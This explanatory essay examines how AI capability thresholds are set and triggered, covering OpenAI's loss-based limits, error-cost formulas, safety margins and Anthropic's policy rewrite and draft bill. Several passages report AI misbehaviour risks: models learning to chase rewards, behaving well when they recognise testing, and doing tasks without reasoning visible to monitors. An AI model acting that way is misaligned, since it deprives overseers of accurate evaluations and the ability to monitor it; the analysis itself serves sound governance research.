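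In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure. According to the passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

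Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, equivalent to about 47%, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November scores 0.732, or about 48%. The remaining gap looks tiny, but Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear as models close it.

How soon a model would reach that range depends on which trend continues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months at the recent rate. At the old rate,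 it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR found their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not accelerated to the same degree. The ratio is also large because the earlier decline was so slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reinforcement learning made the models far more capable.

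The curve may not be exact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected its shape was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI's sample of test text was small and that the figures might not be corrected for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Tokenizers cause a more serious problem when a limit applies to several companies. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 730. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.73 and 0.56, and the second company appears to have gone far past Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim raised this objection because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that the company had not yet made a specific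 proposal. The adjustment is easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same loss.

The choice of text for measuring loss has no such simple solution. OpenAI measured loss on its own code. A developer that adds more code to its training data could lower this number without improving its model's ability in biology to the same extent. Loss tracks ability best when the training data stay the same, but they rarely do across companies or model generations.

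### Kaplan's three objections

Loss still has advantages. 机器之心 lists four from Pachocki's argument: it summarises broad ability in one number, it saturates less easily than a benchmark, it may give warning of abilities nobody is testing for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The third depends on loss falling smoothly even when test scores jump suddenly. Ajeya Cotra also welcomed OpenAI's data and called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it is a poor basis for a limit.

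Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
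| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Loss and AECI score are also only loosely connected in Anthropic's newer models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by only 4.8 points. This is the strongest of the three objections, because it is based on existing models and the errors are large.

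Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model. They could change how they end the pretraining run, add other training objectives or use test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, but to lower a capability score, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

Measured loss, like a failed test, may understate what a model can do. It shows that the model predicts text at least this well, but a little more training might reveal that it can do better. An auditor could give every model the same short course of extra training before measuring it, which would catch some attempts to manipulate the loss. But this is a form of elicitation, so the auditor would have to decide how much is enough. Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives,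 but conceded that a developer who wanted to manipulate it could do so easily.

The third objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining might apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, Kaplan gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

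Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain its good behaviour. Stronger pretraining also has a known danger, because OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve too. The incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning seems real, but the claim that the shift would make models less safe is unproven.

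These objections defeat a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's plan also mentions "other measurements". Kaplan's alternative suggests what those could be. Developers would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Independent evaluators with access like an employee's would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

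Using the index brings back the disputes that loss was supposed to avoid. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR scaled such an index. Anthropic's comparison also favors its own models because it tested Claude in the best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore partly reflect differences in elicitation.

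### Who has to prove the link

With a compute or loss trigger, people can agree that a model has crossed the threshold and still disagree about whether models past that threshold are dangerous. Unlike a dispute over a test score, this disagreement can be debated when lawmakers set the threshold, before a company has a finished model and a reason to want a particular answer. But lawmakers can't settle it permanently, because each improvement in algorithms or reinforcement learning weakens the link between the threshold and the model's abilities.

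This makes compute better suited to deciding who must run tests than to deciding which models are dangerous. A false alarm then means a developer does some unneeded testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may be required to examine it.

The EU's rules limit errors in both directions by letting either side argue from capability, but the burden of proof differs. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to show that it is not a systemic risk, while the Commission has to find a model below the threshold and make the case for designating it, often with less information than the company has. As better algorithms bring dangerous abilities below the threshold, the burden of proof moves from the company to the regulator. SB 53 as enacted gives California no power to designate an individual model below 10^26 FLOP, so a capable model below that threshold stays outside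 most of the duties even if everyone agrees that it is dangerous.

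## When to trigger a rule on an uncertain measurement

People will sometimes have to apply a rule based on a test score, a compute total or a loss figure while they still disagree about what the measurement shows. Some argue that a costly rule should wait until the evidence is sound, and others that it should apply until someone shows that the danger is absent.

The argument for waiting has these steps:

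1. A rule that imposes heavy costs on a developer needs a justification.
2. The justification is that the model has a dangerous ability.
3. The evidence for this is a measurement that competent people dispute.
4. A disputed measurement does not establish that the model has the ability.
5. So the rule should not take effect until people settle the dispute.

Cohere, an AI developer, has reasoned similarly. Its framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, leaves out risks such as self-replication because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

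The second step is the weakest. A good chance that the model has the ability can also justify a rule, just as an airline grounds a plane with a suspected crack before anyone has proved it is there. The fourth step is true but less important than it sounds, because "disputed" covers very different cases. After hearing both sides, a fair observer might put the chance of danger at 2% in one case and 70% in another.

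The precautionary argument starts from the possible harm:

1. If the model has the ability and nobody adds safeguards, the harm could be enormous and irreversible.
2. The safeguards cost much less, and the developer can remove them later.
3. The measurement does not rule the ability out.
4. When people can't rule out a far greater, irreversible loss, they should accept the smaller one.
5. So the safeguards should apply until someone shows that the ability is absent.

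Anthropic and OpenAI acted on this reasoning when they adopted biological safeguards in 2025. But taken literally, the fourth step would justify any safeguard on any model, because nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability. The second step also fails for some rules, since a company that halts training for six months can't get the time back.

Both sides accept that the measurement is uncertain, but they disagree about how harmful each kind of mistake would be and who has to prove what.

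### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has passed the feared level. Let C be the loss from a false alarm, and L the extra loss from a miss compared with having had the safeguards in place. L therefore already accounts for the losses the safeguards would have caused.

If the rule takes effect, it is a mistake only if the ability is absent, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p)C. If the rule does not take effect, the expected cost is pL. Triggering the rule is the better choice when

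pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (C = 1 and L = 20), the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The formula also shows how bad each side assumes a false alarm is compared with a miss, and both assumptions are hard to defend once stated. Requiring 95% certainty before acting means treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, while acting on any chance at all means treating a miss as infinitely worse than a false alarm.

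Applying the rule requires turning a test score into a probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises current thresholds for skipping this step and treating models on one side of a line as risky and those on the other as safe.

Suppose the feared level is 50 points, the test's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, and nobody had a particular expectation about the model beforehand. If the model scores s, the chance that its true level is at least 50 is 1 − Φ((50 − s)/8), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. This chance reaches 4.8% when the score is 1.67 standard deviations below 50, so the trigger belongs at 50 − 1.67 × 8, or near 37. That leaves a safety margin of about 13 points.

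If weak elicitation also makes the test understate ability by 5 points, a score of 32 indicates a level of about 37, so the trigger should be near 32. The table shows the same calculation for other costs.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Cut-off probability | Trigger score | Trigger score if the test understates ability by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 45 |
| 5 | 17% | 42 | 37 |
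| 20 | 4.8% | 37 | 32 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 31 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 25 | 20 |

Prior expectations can change these results a lot. If earlier models give good reason to expect a level of about 30, with a standard deviation of 10, a high score is more likely to be partly luck, and the trigger for L = 20 rises from 37 to about 46. A developer can fairly argue for the higher trigger when its new model is a small step from the last one, but it should write down its expectation before it sees the score.

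### Estimating the cost of a miss

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the harm from misuse. For each route to harm, the method multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $20 million of damage, and a model raises the success rate from 1% to 1.5%. The extra expected harm is 1,000 × 0.005 × $20 million, or $100 million a year. If safeguards would prevent nearly all of this and a false alarm costs $5 million a year, a miss is about 20 times as costly as a false alarm.

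The method also multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. If publishing the weights made L five times as large, the trigger in the example would fall from 37 to 31. A score of 34 could then justify safeguards for an open-weight model but not for a closed one.

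L also depends on what other companies have released. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. If rivals' models already gave attackers 90% of the help a new model would, L would fall from 20 to 2, and the trigger would rise to about 47. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, all their triggers rise together. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that comparisons with a shifting baseline can hide an increase in total risk. A regulator can avoid this by estimating L for the whole industry.

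### Who has to produce the evidence

The consequences of error determine how strong the evidence has to be. Policymakers must separately decide who has to produce it, and that decision affects how well developers test their models.

Suppose careless testing doubles the standard deviation of the error from 8 points to 16. If the rule applies once there is a 4.8% chance that the model is past 50, the score that triggers it falls from 37 to 23. The developer needs a much lower score to avoid the rule, so it has a reason to test carefully. If the regulator instead had to be 95% sure that the model was past 50, careless testing would raise the trigger from 63 to 76, and a developer could escape the rule by testing badly.

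The developer has the model, its training records and the staff who built it, so it can usually produce evidence more cheaply than a regulator can. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer once there is some sign of danger. The EU does this by presuming that a model trained above a compute threshold poses systemic risk and letting the provider argue otherwise. The reason is weaker for a small company that can't afford large trials.

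A developer should not have to prove that the chance of danger is zero, because nobody could. With the costs above, it has to show only that the chance is below 4.8%. Unlike the precautionary argument, the rule-out standard therefore limits what a developer must prove.

### Safety margins in practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to take account of possible changes and uncertainties in

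- the sources of risk, such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as weak elicitation or the poor record of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which attackers might get around or switch off.

The Code does not specify the size of the margin. In the worked example, 13 points cover random error and 5 cover weak elicitation. If the model could gain another 3 points before its next assessment, the trigger would drop to about 29. Weak safeguards are a reason to require stronger protection once a model passes the trigger, but they should not be added to the margin because they do not affect what the model can do.

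A developer that signs the Code may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. Its report to the EU's AI Office must give details of the margin and describe the foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold. The developer chooses the size of the margin, but these duties let the AI Office question it.

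Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds to keep an adequate "safety buffer".

The company also recognises that outsiders may try far harder than its own testers to elicit dangerous abilities, which calls for caution. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. In the example, a developer can drop the 5-point correction if its testers get as much out of the model as anyone could.

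When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may change the threshold instead of adding safeguards if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This could correct a badly placed threshold, but it could also let the company dismiss a valid warning. Outsiders can judge which has happened only if the company publishes its reasons and the size of the buffer before the critical level.

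### Combining several tests

A developer can rely less on any one measurement by using several tests, but the effect depends on how it combines the results. Suppose three tests have independent errors, and each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and misses 30% of dangerous ones. The last two columns of the table show the expected loss from errors, with C = 1 and L = 20, for a model with a 20% or a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing.

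| When the rule takes effect | False alarms | Misses | Cost at 20% | Cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only, and it is positive | 10% | 30% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| Any one of three is positive | 27% | 3% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Two of three are positive | 3% | 22% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| All three are positive | 0.1% | 66% | 2.63 | 0.66 |
| Always, without testing | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Requiring all three tests to be positive before acting misses two-thirds of dangerous models. Requiring two positives is slightly better than the other options when danger is unlikely, but at a 20% chance of danger it costs more than applying the safeguards to every model without testing. With these costs, acting on any one positive test is best when the chance of danger is between about 6% and 57%. Above that, applying the safeguards to every model costs less.

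These results depend heavily on the tests' errors being independent. Suppose the same team runs all three tests with the same poor tools, and this weak elicitation makes all three miss the same 20% of dangerous models. Each test still misses 30% overall, but the rule that acts on any one positive result now misses 20% of dangerous models instead of 3%. It still gives false alarms for 27% of harmless ones. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the rule's expected loss rises from 0.32 to 1.02, which is again worse than applying the safeguards without testing.

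Adding more tests with the same weakness would hardly reduce misses. Having an outside team run one of the three tests with its own tools would cut misses from 20% to about 6%, if its errors were independent of the others. Leaked questions can instead cause false alarms on all three tests at once, if the model has memorised the answers. When a developer reports that several tests agree, readers should therefore ask whether the tests could all be wrong for the same reason.

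### Graded bands with graded duties

A single threshold triggers every duty at the same score, although some duties cost much more than others. Each duty has its own C and L, so each should take effect at its own score. The table applies the same test as before to invented costs, with L as the additional harm each duty would prevent.

| Duty | C | L | Cut-off probability | Begins at a score of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
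| More frequent testing and monitoring | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | 31 |
| Safeguards before release | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 37 |
| A halt to further training | 10 | 40 | 20% | 43 |

A developer and a regulator can still disagree about whether a model's score should be 36 or 38, but with these bands the dispute is about safeguards before release rather than a halt to training. The extra boundaries create more opportunities for dispute, but each dispute has smaller consequences.

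Safety regulators in other industries already use bands. Ziosi and colleagues describe a common three-band approach, which separates risks that nothing can justify, risks that an operator must reduce as far as reasonably practicable, and risks low enough to accept. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The middle band spans a factor of 100, so a moderate error in the estimate will often leave a plant in the same band.

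AI developers have moved toward graded responses. Meta's 2025 framework had three levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a comparison of company policies. Meta could release a model at the moderate level, would not release one at the high level, and would stop developing one at the critical level. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" below its critical ones for some risks. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and one at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

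Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the tracked levels an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment. Bands reduce the consequences of a wrong judgment but don't make the judgment independent of the company.

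### How well companies justify their thresholds

A company could justify a threshold by stating how much harm it fears, what probability of that harm it would accept, and how a test score relates to that probability. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 expressed acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, or documented how the company had decided what was acceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept, so nobody can check whether its thresholds are set at the right level.

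None of the twelve frameworks showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within the company's own limits. Eight scored 10% or less on their use of numerical thresholds. These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could have better reasons than it has published, but a regulator has to enforce the written version.

A numerical limit alone is not enough to decide when to trigger a rule. In 2025, xAI set limits under which its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half of the time on a test called MASK. These limits cover refusal and honesty rather than capability. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not linked them to particular threat scenarios or safeguards.

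A company that is unsure where to set a threshold can also end up without one. Anthropic's May 2025 policy described dangerous hacking abilities but left the threshold undecided because the right level was not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues report that the company dropped the category in February 2026 without resolving the question, though it continued to test for these abilities. Those who argue for waiting would recommend this outcome, but it protects nobody if the danger arises before the science is settled.

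Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often apply their thresholds without safety margins, although regulatory documents such as the EU Code call for such margins. A threshold with no margin is set at the feared capability level itself, which makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a miss.

### Objections to triggering early

Critics can object that nobody knows C or L, and Anterola and colleagues give this objection some support. They could not justify a numerical threshold for biological risk because the evidence was too thin. Even for hacking, where they thought the method workable, they had to assume many of the values. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to quantify.

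Every trigger implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if no one estimates that ratio. A rough estimate can be good enough. In the example, raising the ratio, L, from 10 to 100 lowers the trigger only from 39 to 31. If people agree merely that a miss is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a score of 45 should trigger the rule and a score of 20 should not. They need a better estimate only for scores between 25 and 39. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar approach from climate planning, called robust decision making, in which planners look for choices that hold up across many possible futures. They note that it remains largely untested for frontier AI.

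This reply is less convincing for the most extreme harms. A cut-off of 0.1% depends on how often very large measurement errors occur, and nobody has run enough tests to know. If the standard deviation is still 8 points but errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The trigger for L = 20 then rises only from 37 to 39, but the trigger for L = 1,000 falls from 25 to 3, so almost any model would set it off. For catastrophes on that scale, the formula can show that a large margin is necessary, but not how large it should be.

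Another objection to a margin that wide is that every new model will trigger the rule. If ordinary harmless models score 40, a trigger at 37 can't separate them from dangerous ones. The EU's compute threshold could create a similar problem. The EU Code's safety chapter was written for about five to 15 companies, but its drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

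A rule that catches every model may still be the correct choice if missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm. For example, if each new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, every new model should have the safeguards. Lawmakers should then call the rule a general requirement and judge it by its total burden, because the test no longer affects which models need safeguards.

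Developers can also narrow the margin by measuring more precisely. Halving the error from 8 to 4 points would raise the trigger from 37 to 43, so models that score 40 would no longer trigger the rule. Averaging four repeated tests would achieve this if their errors were independent, but it wouldn't remove an error that all four share. If developers can't reduce the error, graded duties can at least limit the wide margin to less burdensome measures. The objection to a wide margin remains strong for a burdensome measure such as a halt to training, which should require a much higher probability of danger.

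Frequent false alarms may also lead people to stop taking alarms seriously. In the example with three tests, suppose 5% of models are dangerous and the rule is triggered by any one positive result. About 84% of alarms will then be false. If staff or officials then ignore one alarm in five, the rule will effectively miss 22% of dangerous models. The two-out-of-three rule misses as many but gives only a tenth as many false alarms. The simple formula doesn't account for the credibility lost by triggering early.

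Developers can limit the damage from false alarms by making the consequences of a trigger automatic, so that they take effect even if no one believes the model is dangerous. They can also announce the expected rate of false alarms in advance and describe a trigger as "we could not rule this out" instead of "this model is dangerous", so that a false alarm looks less like a failed prediction. Removing safeguards promptly when better evidence shows they are unnecessary would also help, since people have less reason to resent temporary precautions.

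These measures work best inside a company, which can require its staff to follow a rule. They are less effective at persuading rival developers and governments. Anthropic, for example, found that its ambiguous evidence on biological risks was a weak argument for others to act.

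## Who settles a dispute and how a threshold is revised

The developer usually supplies every number in these calculations, from the chance that a model is dangerous to the harm a false alarm would do. It also writes the threshold, chooses and runs the test, interprets the score, and can amend the policy afterwards. The developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, because it has to delay its product, while other people suffer most of the harm from a miss. Even a conscientious developer therefore has a reason to read an unclear score as a pass.

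Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Anthropic has acknowledged this pressure, and GovAI reports that it was one of the justifications for the company's policy rewrite in February 2026.

### Four possible judges

An outside evaluator, a regulator or a court could make the decision instead. Each needs different access and suits a different standard of proof.

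| Who decides | Access needed | Suitable standard of proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has it already | Show in writing that the chance of danger is below a stated limit | Pays for false alarms |
| An outside evaluator | Unreleased models without safeguards, raw test records, interviews with staff | A best estimate with its range of error | Depends on the developer for access and often for money |
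| A regulator | The legal power to demand the same things, and staff who can use them | A cut-off based on the costs of the two mistakes | May lack expertise or act for political reasons |
| A court | Records and testimony from both sides | A low standard for a short order, a higher one for a lasting order | Cannot rerun the tests, and may take months |

Outside evaluators can get deep access, as METR did at Anthropic, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also limit it. A regulator can insist on access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code.

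Courts usually decide civil cases by whether a claim is more likely true than not, a standard that fits capability thresholds badly. Suppose a regulator estimates a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. By the earlier formula, the regulator should act at any chance above about 5%, yet it would lose in court if it had to prove the model dangerous. Lawmakers can avoid this by having the court decide whether it is more likely than not that the chance of danger exceeds 5%. This keeps the familiar standard without treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

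The four can also share the work. An evaluator is best suited to measuring, a regulator to deciding quickly what should follow from the result, and a court to checking afterwards whether the regulator used its power properly.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy linked each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic cited a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, it argued, and if one company stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Inconclusive biology tests were another reason.

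The new policy replaces the pause with risk reports, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and review by outsiders. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its public models and its riskier internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The roadmap sets out goals that Anthropic says "are not hard commitments" but against which it will grade its own progress.

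Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development may continue. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no stock in Anthropic, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already pose.

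External review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewers.

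The rules for a review are fairly strong once it begins. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their organisation should not depend on AI companies for its survival. They see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its conclusions or redactions, and can't stop them from criticising its conduct.

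Anthropic announced in November that it had met the AI research threshold, which ought to make such reviews compulsory for heavily redacted reports. But the company based the announcement on future models and the overall pace of progress, while the review clause applies to models that have crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that no current model qualifies. The policy gives nobody outside the company the power to decide that question, although the trust could request a review anyway.

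### Did discretion replace commitment?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it. He thinks the old policy did some good, since it pushed the whole company to make its models resist attempts to extract help with biological weapons. But the next level implied protecting the models from state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that in time without halting development, perhaps for years. Staff had responded well to a hard goal when they could reach it, but an unreachable one gave them little direction and put pressure on the company to find that its models were still below the threshold.

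Karnofsky also argues that a company will stop being able to show that its models are safe long before it can persuade anyone else that they are dangerous. A pause during that period would look like a false alarm, and competitors would treat it as an opportunity. On this view, a promise to pause then commits the company to an act that may not improve safety.

Critics argue that the rewrite replaced a commitment with discretion. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk is high, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply with its policy. As GovAI points out, such a report would not cause the public reaction that breaking a promise to pause would have. Some people also felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the old promise was binding.

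Anthropic's promise was never fully binding. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second extended this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were "rather negative" about the rewrite at first, but came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the exception. They also valued the new reports, especially the coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still object, mainly because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

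Karnofsky argues convincingly that heavy consequences can bias the people who measure. That is a reason to make the consequences lighter, but it is also a reason to give the measuring to someone who doesn't bear them. Anthropic mostly did the first. In November it declared a threshold met, when doing so no longer required it to stop anything. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when less depends on the answer, but a threshold with such light consequences also protects people less.

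Anthropic seems to agree that the second remedy would be better if it were available. Version 3.0 of the policy recommends that third parties, probably under national regulation, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

### The standard of proof in Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

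The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. A judge would therefore have to assess from scratch whether the testers had tried hard enough or whether leaked questions had raised a score.

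The word "imminent" makes the case harder still, because a capability test can show that a model would help a novice make a weapon but not that anyone is about to try. Read strictly, the draft would let the government act on evidence of an approaching attack but not on a capability threshold alone, which is close to the opposite of a rule-out standard.

Under the draft, the court also had to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court had no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the earlier formula, the court would count the harm from a false alarm (C) and might leave out the harm from a miss (L). If L is zero, the cut-off C / (C + L) is 100%, and only certainty would be enough. A judge would hardly ignore a risk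 to 50 lives that the government had already proved, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would still favour the developer.

Under the draft, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Anthropic (2026) had mentioned licensing evaluators in its June policy proposals, so the draft was weaker than the framework it was meant to put into law.

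Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He said the harm figures came from California law and were probably due for review. California, however, uses those figures to define the risks that companies must assess and report on, a much lighter consequence than a ban.

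In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply and argues that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Workplace safety law already comes close to this, because a court can issue a temporary order against an imminent danger without first hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz recognises that officials could abuse this power, or the threat of it.

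A short temporary order seems the best compromise. If it lapses after, say, two weeks unless the government persuades a court to extend it, a false alarm causes relatively little disruption, so a low standard of proof is enough. A lasting order is more disruptive and should need stronger evidence. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. It is also open to discussing the burden of proof but has not committed to lowering it.

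### Where the American bills stand

Anthropic's draft competes with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Act would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the Act sets standards for the evaluators.

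The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, run a system of outside audits. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, auditors would examine companies twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked, and would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the authorities.

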